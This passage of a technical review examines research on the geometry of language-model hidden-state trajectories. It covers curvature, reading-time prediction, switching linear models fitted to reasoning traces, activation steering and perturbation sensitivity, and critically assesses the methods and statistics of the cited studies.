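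In a harder version, each of 16 hidden places could produce any of four words, and the researchers withheld some word pairs from the context. Paths across these unseen pairs were still 0.6 standard deviations straighter after a long context, which supports the view that the model learned more than word pairs.

The pattern did not hold when the model had to learn a task from examples, such as naming a country's capital. The researchers divided each example into a question ("Q: Latvia"), a fixed template ("A:") and an answer ("Riga"). The template's path became steadily straighter with more examples, but the answer's path did not change. The analysis included only correct answers, so straightening is not necessary for a correct prediction. In a set of riddles, the answer's path was one standard deviation less straight after eight examples than after one. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that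 models use different mechanisms for different tasks.

### Curvature and uncertainty

If a straight path makes prediction easier, the model should be more confident after one. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) averaged the last three angles before each token and used the result to predict the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the relationship was strongest in the middle layers, where the paths are straightest. The correlation there peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for about 2% of the variation in entropy. The length of the vectors and the distance between them predicted entropy less well in those layers. In Pythia, the correlation rose sharply about 0.7% of the way through training, as curvature fell.

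King and colleagues also moved one token's vector at a middle layer by a fifth of a step in each of 300 random directions, leaving the text unchanged, and measured the new entropy. Changes in curvature had no reliable relationship with changes in entropy when the directions came from the whole space, from a random plane or from the directions in which all the data varied most. When they came from the plane of the text's own last two steps, higher curvature reliably went with higher entropy. In Pythia's late layers this relationship reversed, but moving the vector there also scrambled the ranking of candidate tokens.

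This is better evidence than a correlation because the words stayed the same, but it does not isolate the effect of curvature. Within that plane, increasing the angle moves the newest vector back towards the vector from two tokens earlier. The model's predictions may become less certain because the vector now contains more outdated information, regardless of the path's shape. Moving the vector the same distance towards an unrelated token's vector would help distinguish these explanations.

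In a final experiment, small GPT-2 models were trained on 100 million tokens with either a penalty or a reward for curvature in layers 7 and 8. The penalty slightly lowered entropy on all three test sets, and the reward raised it on two. These comparisons used only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction. The loss on held-out text was about the same in every case, so straighter paths made the models slightly more confident but no better at predicting the next token.

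### Reading times

People take longer over some words than others, and surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, predicts much of the difference. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, asked whether the path of a model's vectors predicts anything more. The method fits a straight line to the vectors of three successive words, extends it by one word and measures the distance to the actual vector. With three points, the predicted vector is

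(−2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃) / 3

For the path in the earlier example this gives (3, 1.33). The fourth point is (1, 2), so the extrapolation error is 2.11.

Barenholtz used reading times from 181 people for ten stories totaling about 10,000 words. In GPT-2 small, extrapolation error was barely correlated with surprisal (0.044). Compared with words that were low on both measures, readers spent about 4% longer on words with high surprisal alone and 0.8% longer on words with high extrapolation error alone. For a word that takes 300 milliseconds to read, 0.8% is just over 2 milliseconds. Adding extrapolation error to a model that already contained surprisal, word length and word frequency improved its AIC, a score that balances fit against complexity, by 2.5 points. The improvement was 67 points with vectors from Pythia-160M and 13 with vectors from Pythia-410M.

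The effect also appeared in sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers to a wrong interpretation and then correct it. There were only 24 of these sentences, however, and the effect weakened when the analysis allowed for differences between them.

Barenholtz's suggestion that the measure captures momentum is less certain. As evidence, Barenholtz compared the direction of the fitted line with the next step. At layer 6 the absolute cosine averaged 0.44, against a stated chance level of 0.029, and it fell to 0.10 one word later. But the line and the next step share a point, x₃, so unrelated vectors would score about 0.5. The line and the step one word later share no point, so unrelated vectors would score close to zero. Lines fitted to five words have the same problem, since unrelated vectors would score about 0.45 and the measured value was 0.39. The absolute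 value also hides whether the path continued or turned back.

Extrapolation error may instead reflect how unusual a word's vector is. Words with low surprisal and high error included many connectives, such as "and" and "that", whose vectors may differ from those of the nouns and verbs around them. In GPT-2, the size of the last step did not explain the effect, because larger steps went with faster reading and larger errors with slower reading. In Pythia, larger steps and larger errors both went with slower reading. A stricter control would fit the line to the same three vectors in random order. If the resulting error predicted reading times equally well, the direction of the path would not explain the effect.

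*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) used the same stories with Qwen3-4B. The model's path bent more just before the end of a sentence and was straightest at the last word, which is also where people read most slowly. Surprisal then peaked at the first word of the next sentence. The straightest part of the path therefore came right before an especially hard prediction, the opposite of what a simple version of the straightening hypothesis implies.

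When He and colleagues predicted curvature and surprisal, knowing whether a word ended its sentence helped far more with curvature, even after they accounted for grammatical and semantic measures. Curvature therefore contains information about sentence structure that a word's probability mostly lacks. This pattern may arise without a special process in the model for closing sentences, since the last word of a written sentence usually comes with a full stop.

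### Scale and subject matter

*The Geometry of Thought* makes much broader claims about paths, comparing more than 25,000 of them from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B on problems in law, mathematics, science and programming. Recording the vectors in a second pass over the finished text, known as teacher forcing, is sound. As *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) notes, each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so this pass gives the same vectors as generation, apart from rounding.

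According to *The Geometry of Thought*, legal reasoning "crystallises" in the larger model, scientific and mathematical reasoning remain "liquid", and programming forms a "lattice" of separate strategies. The main evidence is the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a set of vectors. The global figure in the table uses one vector per problem. The local figure describes the vectors along a single path and is calculated by dividing the global figure by the published ratio of global to local dimension.

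| Subject | Problems | Global, 8B | Global, 70B | Local, 8B | Local, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 | 51 | about 279 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 | 51 | 51 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 | 51 | about 228 |
| Programming | 164 | 115 | 92 | about 103 | about 84 |

The global figure uses only the vector at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything, so it doesn't describe reasoning paths. The same is true of the clustering score behind the "lattice". The global figure can't exceed the number of problems minus one, so programming, with 164 problems, could not have scored above 163.

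The repeated values are also suspicious, because different subjects and models are unlikely to produce exactly 501 three times and 51 four times by chance. A program would produce this pattern if it computed at most 500 global and 50 local directions and returned the next number when these fell short of 95%. In that case, the "invariance" of mathematics could be an artefact, and so could much of the reported tenfold "untangling" of law, which comes mostly from the rise in the local figure from 51 to about 279.

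Another measure does use the paths, comparing the direction from the first vector to the last across problems. For law, the average cosine with the mean direction rose from 0.72 to 0.94. But generation was capped at 512 tokens, and finished answers end with similar tokens, while answers cut off at the limit can end anywhere. The larger model may have finished more of its legal answers, which would raise the score without any change in how it reasons.

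*The Geometry of Thought* also reports a "universal oscillatory signature", in which the cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 for both models in every subject. The paper attributes this to a conflict between attention and the MLPs. Vectors in random order would give about −0.5 with any architecture, so most of this signature needs no special explanation. The proposed conflict also gives no reason for a path across tokens to zigzag, because attention and MLPs alternate through depth.

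In the most practical result, a small network predicted the last vector of a legal answer from the first vector and the first step. A trained decoder then recovered the answer from the predicted vector with 63.6% accuracy, 10 points above the baselines. The path may be regular enough to predict its end without computing the vectors in between, or the first vector may already contain a good guess at the answer. Training a decoder directly on the first vector would show whether it does.

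Comparisons of this kind also have to account for length. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured directness, the distance between a path's ends divided by the distance travelled. For a random walk of n steps, this is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Models write more on harder problems, and the extra length alone can make their paths look less direct.

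The researchers compared six reasoning-trained models with ordinary versions on 1,500 problems. Harder problems initially had less direct paths, but removing the part of directness that length predicted reversed this relationship in programming, mathematics and logic. On programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the others. On logic problems, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.24. Reasoning training may therefore change the shape of the path on some tasks.

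### Separating the model from the text

In most of these studies, the model processed text written by people, so the path of its hidden vectors is a fixed function of the words and does not depend on the model's own choices. Neighbouring positions also share nearly all of their context, since the vectors at tokens 500 and 501 both depend on the first 500 tokens. If each vector were just the running average of unrelated word vectors, the path would turn by about 90 degrees per word, compared with 120 for the word vectors themselves. Accumulating context can therefore straighten a path considerably without any prediction.

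Untrained networks are a useful control for the effect of architecture. Hidden-state trajectories in GPT-2 XL don't straighten before training, so the architecture alone can't explain the straightening. But this control can't distinguish a model that has learned to extrapolate from one that has learned to store slowly changing information. Shuffling the text can't either, because it both removes the topic's gradual development and makes every word harder to predict.

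Shuffling the recorded vectors keeps each one intact and tests only whether their order matters. *MetaSteer* (2026) and *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) both include a version of this control, though the second fits regimes to sentence-level vectors. For curvature, the shuffled value always averages 120 degrees, so a lower value in the original order shows that order matters but not why.

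Researchers can also check whether the words alone would give the same result as the hidden vectors. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise types of reasoning step from the words or from the position in the text. Both worked to some extent, but classifiers that used hidden vectors were better in all three models. For reading times, an equivalent test would compare pairs of words with the same surprisal but different extrapolation errors. Barenholtz proposes such an experiment, which would separate the two measures more cleanly than a regression.

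These controls cannot show that one point on the path causes the next, because the network never computes a vector from others in the same layer. One could bend a middle-layer path at one token, which would affect later tokens in the layers above through the cache, and check whether their vectors there shift as a proposed rule predicts. King and colleagues bent the path but measured only the prediction at the token they had changed.

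## Fitted models: latent dynamical systems learned from reasoning traces

Researchers need a rule that connects hidden vectors in order to predict how changing the hidden vector at one token will affect later ones. Several groups have fitted such rules to the vectors that language models produce while writing out their reasoning, usually taking one vector per sentence. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have to infer the rule from recordings. A fitted rule can be a useful surrogate, meaning a stand-in that forecasts well and takes little compute, even if it isn't the mechanism that produced the data.

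### Why fixed points explained recurrent networks

Researchers can inspect the update rule of an artificial network, but they must estimate the rule of a brain from its activity, as *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* points out. The simplest estimate is a linear dynamical system, which *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* writes as

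x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + d

Here y is the recorded activity, u is the outside input, and x is a latent vector, which is not observed directly. Fitting the model means finding matrices A, B and C and a vector d that reproduce the recordings.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, had an easier problem, because they wanted to explain trained recurrent networks whose rule they already knew. If F(x) is the velocity of the hidden vector x, then

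q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

is zero only at a fixed point. They minimised q from many starting points along the network's own trajectories. This also finds saddles, which attract the vector along some directions and repel it along others, and which a simulation would almost never settle on. In their two-dimensional example,

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

the fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian at (0, 0) has eigenvalues of 0.37 and −1.37, so small displacements grow along one direction and shrink along another. This point is a saddle. At the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, which makes them attractors. A trajectory that passes near the saddle ends at one attractor or the other, depending on which side it passes.

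Their largest network had 1,000 units and stored three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Searches from 600 starting points found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network used a saddle to switch memories, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of one pulse. The trajectories came closer to the saddle as the pulse grew, until it was large enough to switch the network to the new memory. In another network, which averaged its last two inputs, they replaced the full update rule with a series of linear rules, each taken from the nearest point where the network's state changes slowly. The replacement roughly reproduced the network's response to new inputs.

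This worked because a recurrent network's hidden vector is its complete state, so between pulses the current vector alone determines the next one. A transformer also uses its cache and the new token, so researchers can't find fixed points of the transformer's own rule by searching one layer's hidden vectors. They have to fit a separate rule to those vectors, as neuroscientists do.

### One step with two regimes

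A single linear rule can't have two separate attracting points, so researchers often fit several rules and let a hidden regime select among them. *Latent neural population dynamics underlying breathing, opioid-induced respiratory depression and gasping* used a version with two regimes to describe neurons recorded during breathing. In a basic switching linear dynamical system, the regime z follows a Markov chain and the continuous vector x follows the rule for the current regime:

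P(zₜ₊₁ = j, given zₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + b + noise, with A and b taken from regime zₜ₊₁

Suppose x is a single number, regime 1 has the rule x → 0.5x + 1, and regime 2 has the rule x → 0.5x + 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the system stays in its regime with probability 0.9 at each step. An observer sees x = 4 and believes that the system is in regime 1 with probability 0.8. The probability of regime 1 at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The rules give 3 and 5, so the forecast for the next x is 0.74 × 3 + 0.26 × 5 = 3.52.

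If the next value is 5, it fits regime 2 much better, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of regime 2 from 0.26 to 0.72. Predicting that same value with the revised probabilities gives 4.44, which reduces the error from 1.48 to 0.56, but this isn't a real forecast because the revised probabilities already depend on the value being predicted.

Researchers usually fit the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the regime probabilities at every step and refitting each rule to the steps that probably belong to it. The estimates normally use the whole sequence, including later steps, which is appropriate for fitting but would make a test of forecasting too easy.

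### Four regimes in written reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied the method to reasoning traces from eight language models. They recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence, which gave about 9,800 traces and 40,000 transitions between sentences. Forty directions accounted for about half the variance. A single linear rule for all transitions had an R² of about 0.51, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

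The errors of this rule formed several clusters, which Carson and Reisizadeh interpreted as different phases of reasoning. They chose four regimes and reported an R² of 0.68 on traces not used for fitting. A separate comparison gives 0.74 for what appears to be the same model:

| Fitted model | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
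| Single linear rule | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, constant shifts only | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.74 and 0.58 is the fairest measure of what switching adds, because those two models use the same 40 dimensions. The often-quoted gap between 0.68 and 0.51 also reflects other differences.

Successive sentences tend to have similar vectors, so the first baseline should be a forecast of no change. Carson and Reisizadeh don't report its score, but the last row of the table suggests an upper limit. The model in that row adds one of four constant shifts to the current vector, and a no-change forecast is the same model with every shift set to zero. Fitted shifts should rarely do worse than zero shifts, so a no-change forecast would probably score 0.35 or less. The linear rule therefore captures more than the similarity between successive vectors, but much of its advantage could come from predicting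 a return towards the average. If the statistics of the vectors stay the same along a trace and a no-change forecast scores 0.35, then moving every vector a third of the way towards the overall average would score about 0.46.

The researchers also discarded transitions in which the vector moved by 10 units or less, and didn't report how many. A no-change forecast is most accurate on these transitions. If the squared jump were 0.2 times the variance in half the transitions and equal to the variance in the other half, a no-change forecast would score 0.4 overall but 0 on the large jumps alone. The published scores therefore apply only to sentences where the vector moves a long way, and someone monitoring a model live wouldn't know in advance which sentences those were. The filter could also help create clusters, since removing the middle of a bell curve leaves two humps, although this effect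 is weaker in many dimensions.

A more serious concern is that the forecasts may use hindsight. The paper's forecasting formula requires regime probabilities based only on the sentences so far. But the researchers compute these probabilities with an algorithm that runs forwards and backwards through the trace, and their appendix defines them using all the sentences, including the one to be predicted. If the published scores rely on that definition, they have the flaw in the example above.

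Assigning regimes in hindsight can make them look useful even where none exist. If forecasting errors follow a single bell curve centred on zero, labelling each error as positive or negative after seeing it and then "predicting" the average of its group accounts for 64% of the variance. In the table, switching between regimes removes 38% of the error that one regime leaves. The hindsight effect would be smaller in 40 dimensions than in one, so it may not explain the whole gain, but only forecasts from past sentences could show how much is real.

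The clusters may also simply result from pooling eight models. If each model had its own typical pattern of errors, a regime would partly identify the model rather than a phase of reasoning. The traces average only about four transitions each, so there are few chances to see a switch between regimes within a trace.

Rules fitted to a single model carry over to new tasks. Rules fitted to Llama 2 70B's answers to mathematics problems had an R² of 0.73 on the same kind of problem and 0.65 on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. On traces from Mistral 7B, R² fell to 0.48 and 0.37. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched the coordinates of two models whose hidden vectors have different sizes. Without a meaningful match, the remaining accuracy might come from something generic, such as the return to the average.

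### Forecasting a change of belief

In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B on twelve themes, including health myths and conspiracy theories. They collected about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences each. After each sentence, they scored acceptance of the false claim from the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false". They fitted three regimes, for rejection, uncertainty and acceptance, because the scores clustered near 0 and 1.

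The fitted model predicted whether the language model would end up accepting the claim with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. The paper's table lists 55% and 52% for a linear rule and 68% and 65% for a small recurrent network, but its text gives a range of 62% to 78% for the competing methods. Neither includes the obvious baseline of predicting acceptance whenever the trace contains misleading prompts.

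The prompts also complicate the claim that the model "slips" from one regime to another, because the vectors were responding to a change in input made from outside the system. The researchers simulated this response by adding displacements estimated from the real misled traces. The simulated changes of belief match the real ones partly because of this step, so the match is weak evidence for the fitted internal dynamics.

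### Does training for reasoning make regimes persist?

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* uses regimes to compare base models with versions trained further for reasoning. It covers four pairs of models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers took the vector at the last token of each sentence and compressed it with CEBRA, a small contrastive encoder that learns to place neighbouring sentences of an answer close together, and distant sentences or sentences from different problems far apart. They then fitted a switching linear model to the compressed vectors and chose the number of regimes with BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

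Persistence is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same. The reported distance is how far the transition probabilities are from uniform switching, in which every regime is equally likely to come next. The table gives averages over the test sets, with the base model first in each cell. The last column is calculated from the two columns before the reported distance.

| Model pair | Regimes in effective use | Persistence | Distance from uniform | Persistence − 1/regimes |
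|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The title refers to persistent states, but persistence barely changes in two of the four pairs, and it falls in 4 of 16 comparisons on individual test sets. The researchers therefore emphasise the distance from uniform switching, which rises in every pair, as evidence of "more differentiated" transitions. But the last column shows that this measure adds almost nothing to the other two. If a system stays in its regime with probability p and otherwise moves to any of the other K − 1 regimes with equal probability, its distance from uniform switching is p − 1/K. The published distances are within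 0.02 of this value, so they provide no evidence that reasoning models prefer particular routes between regimes.

Persistence is hard to compare between models with different numbers of regimes. A system that picks its next regime uniformly at random stays in the same one half the time if there are two regimes, but only a fifth of the time if there are five. In a separate analysis with five regimes for every model, the reasoning version had higher persistence in all 12 comparisons. This seems fairer, but by the paper's own theory, a fit with more regimes than the data need can split one regime into several copies with identical rules. Movement between the copies then counts as switching, which lowers persistence without changing the predictions. This could penalise base models that need only two or three regimes. For the base Qwen 1.5B model on MATH-500, persistence was 0.88 with the two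 regimes chosen by BIC and 0.59 with five.

The Llama 8B and Qwen 32B pairs avoid most of this difficulty because both versions in each pair use a similar number of regimes. Persistence rises by 0.12 in the Llama pair and 0.05 in the Qwen pair. This is reasonable evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning causes persistence in general. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 reasoning traces and fitted regimes at several stages, persistence fell. They suggest that longer or more extensive training might be necessary.

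The encoder could also have produced some of the persistence, since it learns to keep neighbouring sentences together. To test this, the researchers retrained it on randomly chosen, non-adjacent sentences from the same answer. Reasoning models still had higher persistence in all 12 comparisons with five regimes. On grade-school problems, for example, persistence fell from 0.57 to 0.44 for Qwen 1.5B's base version but stayed at about 0.82 for its reasoning version. The encoder therefore affects the size of the difference but doesn't explain it.

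The difference also remained when the comparison was restricted to grade-school problems that both versions solved. In the 14-billion-parameter pair, an average regime lasted 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the reasoning model. But these averages don't account for answer length. If one model spends three sentences on a calculation and another spends nine, the second model's "calculation" regime will last three times as long, even if both solve the problem in the same way. Measuring each regime as a share of the whole answer would help separate persistence from wordiness.

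### How much the fit puts in

To test whether the regimes depend on sentence order, the researchers shuffled each trace and refitted the model. In the reasoning version of Qwen 1.5B, the average regime on grade-school problems shortened from 6.1 sentences to 2.1. The switching model's R² also went from 0.05 above that of a single linear rule to 0.25 below it. These losses suggest that hindsight isn't producing the gains, because if it were, the method should have found spurious regimes in the shuffled data too.

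The control shows that order matters, but it can't distinguish abrupt switching from gradual change. A vector that drifts slowly across a space divided into regions will stay in each region for a while, and shuffling will destroy these runs. Several linear rules can also approximate one smoothly curved rule, so a modest gain over a single linear rule is not evidence of separate regimes. In the three model pairs tested, the gains on GSM8K and MATH-500 ranged from 0.035 to 0.116. In every pair, switching improved prediction less for the reasoning version than for the base version on both sets of problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training makes the regimes more important.

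Another test kept the fitted rules but swapped the regime labels at random. Prediction became much worse, and the researchers concluded that the regimes are "genuinely distinct dynamical modes". But the fitting procedure chooses labels that improve prediction, so swapping them should nearly always make it worse. The earlier example with a single bell curve has no regimes, yet its two artificial groups give an R² of 0.64, and swapping their labels lowers it to −1.91.

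The researchers also tested whether the sequence of regimes has the Markov property. In a Markov chain, squaring the matrix of one-step transition probabilities gives the two-step probabilities. For example, if there are two regimes and the system has a 0.9 chance of staying in either one at each step, the probability that it is in its original regime after two steps is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The regime sequences of reasoning models followed this relation more closely than shuffled sequences did. But shuffled sequences have no memory, so the comparison can't show whether the memory in the original sequences lasts one step or several.

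A second test compared one-step and two-step memory, and usually favoured one step. The test used BIC, which penalises the two-step chain heavily because, with five regimes, that chain has 100 free transition probabilities and the one-step chain has 20.

Both tests also use labels from a fit that assumes a Markov chain. When two rules predict a sentence about equally well, the algorithm chooses the label that best suits the neighbouring sentences under the fitted chain, so some of the pattern comes from the method. The researchers removed a term they describe as encouraging persistence, and their results hardly changed. But this term adds the same amount to every transition count, so it doesn't favour staying over switching, and the fit still assumes a Markov chain without it. A stronger control would be to run the entire analysis on artificial traces that drift as smoothly as the real ones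 but contain no regimes.

### Do regimes correspond to stages of reasoning?

If the regimes are phases of reasoning, they should match the roles sentences play in the reasoning. The same paper used a language model to label each sentence with a stage, such as setting up the problem, computing or checking. In the reasoning version of Qwen 1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Sentences were spread fairly evenly across each model's regimes on these problems, so these percentages are probably well above that regime's share of all sentences.

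In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar fitted switching linear models to 997 mathematics traces from a reasoning version of Llama 8B, using layer 16. They found almost no correspondence between the models' regimes and the reasoning phases. The normalised mutual information between them, which is 0 if two labellings are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly, never exceeded 0.005. The regimes instead followed the position in the text and the type of token.

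The two studies differ in their models, layers and ways of compressing the vectors. Gupta and Kumar found that the directions of greatest variance have no relation to those that distinguish phases, so standard compression discards the relevant information. A contrastive encoder may preserve more of it. Their conclusion that reasoning is continuous is too strong, because a method that discards information about phases would miss them even if they were discrete. Their finding about token types is still a reason for caution about the positive result. Sentences that express uncertainty often share words such as "wait" and "maybe", so a regime could match a stage only because it reflects wording.

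### Steering and pruning with a fitted model

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning* also uses the fitted rules to steer a base model, rather than only to describe recordings. Every 20 tokens, a program compresses the base model's current vector and finds the nearest regime of the reasoning model. It selects the most probable next regime, uses the fitted rules to calculate the direction in which the vector should move, and pushes it that way. The researchers tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, at least one of eight new attempts succeeded on 22% to 60% of these problems, depending on the model and test set.

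They describe this as causal validation of the regimes, but the comparison lacks two essential controls. The 0% baseline comes from how the problems were selected, and eight new attempts without steering would not score zero. If the base model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail eight times in a row fairly often, and the next eight attempts will include a success with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%. With a 3% chance per attempt, that probability is 22%. Luck could therefore produce results in the observed range. They also don't report the effect of random pushes of the same size, which would make the output more varied and might help on problems where the usual approach fails.

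Two details make the push harder to interpret. Because regimes persist about 80% of the time, the most probable next regime is usually the current one, so the program mostly pushes the model toward the regime it is already in. The program also applies the push at the last layer of both models. Later tokens can't attend to that layer's output, so each push can affect later text only by changing the next token. An improvement over proper controls would show that the fitted rules help choose tokens, but not that the model carries a regime forward in its hidden vectors.

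The paper's other application, PrefixGuard, involves no causal claim. It begins four answers, stops each at a quarter of the permitted length, and scores them partly by the time they have spent in regimes associated with failure. It finishes the highest-scoring one, generates additional answers, and selects a final answer by a fixed formula. Self-consistency, a standard method, generates several answers and takes the most common. PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. Its largest gain was 12.5 points and its only loss was 2.1 points.

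This is the best evidence in the paper that the fitted model is useful. However, the researchers used answers labeled correct or incorrect to learn which regimes are associated with failure, whereas self-consistency needs no labels. The score also combines several quantities besides time in those regimes. Comparing it with a simple classifier trained on the same labels and hidden vectors, without regimes or transitions, would show whether the dynamical part contributes anything. The test sets were also small, with 18 to 50 problems in each setting.

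### Surrogate or mechanism

In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas fits a switching linear model with three modes (normal, insight and backtrack) to the scores that a separate grading model gives to each reasoning step, not to the language model's hidden vectors. On grade-school mathematics problems it reached an AUC of 0.850 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination), which was comparable to other strong methods. Its main advantage was more reliable estimates of confidence. These results would be just as useful if the language model itself had no modes, because a surrogate doesn't need to resemble the system it stands in for.

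For this purpose, the relevant tests compare the model with simpler methods that have the same information, measuring accuracy on new traces, the reliability of the predicted probabilities, and the compute required. Forecasts several sentences ahead would be especially informative because their errors can accumulate. Carson and Reisizadeh report that simulated traces reproduce the typical sizes of jumps and the time spent in each regime. This makes their model more credible as a generator of realistic traces, but many different rules could produce the same averages.

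Claims about mechanism need stronger evidence than a close fit. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) test fitting methods on simulated neurons driven by artificial networks, including one that remembers three bits. They know each network's true rule, so they can compare it with the fitted one. They stress that a model can reproduce activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. It may contain features that the real system lacks, and these can even improve its predictions on new data. Outside input and the internal rule can also produce the same activity, so the model may not separate their effects correctly.

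The last problem is particularly relevant to reasoning traces because every token is an input to the next step. The switching models fitted to hidden vectors leave the tokens out and account for their effects through regime changes and noise. Anyone who runs a language model has the complete text, whereas neuroscientists often can't record a brain's inputs. Adding a summary of each new sentence to the fitted rule as an input, like the term B u(t) in the linear model, would show whether the regimes still improve prediction when the rule includes that information.

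A more direct test would adapt the pulse experiment of Sussillo and Barak. Researchers could keep the text fixed, push a middle-layer vector from one regime towards another by increasing amounts, and measure the vectors at later sentences in the layers above. If the regimes are attractors with a boundary between them, the effects of small pushes should fade and a large enough push should cause a lasting switch. If the regimes are only a convenient way to divide a continuous path, the response should grow gradually with the size of the push.

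## Perturbation experiments: sensitivity and repetition in ordinary decoding

Disturbing a model and observing its response tests its dynamics more directly than fitting a rule to recordings. In ordinary decoding, researchers have found that a tiny change to the input can lead to a completely different text, which looks like chaos. But they have also found that a model that has started to repeat itself often continues even when a program forces it to write something else, which looks like an attractor.

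### A tiny change to the prompt

Jaca and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They added random numbers to the embeddings of a prompt without changing its words. In most runs, these numbers formed a vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004. The model then answered both the original and the altered version by greedy decoding, so random sampling could not make the answers differ.

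In about 90% of pairs, the two versions began with identical text. Their final-layer vectors differed slightly, and this difference sometimes shrank as the text went on. Then the texts differed at a token, and the distance between the vectors quickly rose to about its maximum. The other 10% of pairs followed less regular patterns.

The apparent size of the separation depends partly on how the texts are compared. If one answer contains an extra word, a position-by-position comparison pairs different tokens from then on, even if the remaining words are the same. Jaca and colleagues therefore also used measures that compare whole stretches of the two paths. The paths separated on every measure, abruptly on some and gradually on others. Vectors summarising whole sentences separated more smoothly than single-token vectors.

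### The token bottleneck

Greedy decoding explains why the two versions differ so little at first. Suppose the top two candidates have logits of 5.00 and 4.90 in the original version and 4.99 and 4.91 in the altered one. Both versions choose the same token, so both start the next position from the same embedding, and the difference remains only in the cache. At a later step the top two candidates may be almost tied, at 5.001 and 5.000. A shift of 0.002 between them now reverses their order, and the versions continue with different words. How far the versions then diverge depends on those words and hardly at all on the original change.

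This makes it impossible to estimate a Lyapunov exponent soundly. Suppose the gap between two paths stays at 0.001 for 99 tokens and jumps to 0.5 at the hundredth. The average growth rate is ln(500)/100, or 0.062 per token. If the initial gap were 0.000001 and the same near-tie reversed, the rate would be ln(500,000)/100, or 0.13. A true exponent settles on one value as the initial gap shrinks, but this rate keeps rising until the gap is too small to reverse any token, and then it drops to zero. Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly, and they acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate. Farid lists the exponent for text generation as unmeasured.

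As a substitute, Jaca and colleagues propose counting the tokens until the two texts first differ. A low count could mean that small differences grow quickly, or just that near-ties between the top two tokens are common. Suppose the top two logits are within 0.1 of each other at 2% of steps, with all gaps below 0.1 equally likely. A perturbation that shifts the gap by 0.01 in a random direction then changes the top token about once in 1,000 steps, even if the perturbation never grows. Making the perturbation ten times smaller would raise the wait to about 10,000 steps. If the difference instead grew exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, the same reduction would add only about 23 tokens. Measuring the wait over a wide range of perturbation sizes could distinguish the two explanations, but the sizes in the main experiments varied only about twofold.

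### How a change moves through the layers

To find out where a small change could grow, Jaca and colleagues computed separate Jacobians for the parts of each block. In every layer, the MLP and attention each stretch changes in at least one direction. The maximum stretch in attention, measured over all positions together, rises roughly with the square root of the text's length. Normalisation shrinks a change to a large vector by removing the part that points along the vector and dividing the rest by the typical size of the vector's entries. The skip connection passes on the whole change.

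They compare this combination to the stretching and folding that produce chaos in classical systems. But many stable systems also have a maximum stretch above 1. The matrix [0.5 10; 0 0.5] stretches some vectors about tenfold, yet applying it repeatedly shrinks every vector toward zero, because both eigenvalues are 0.5.

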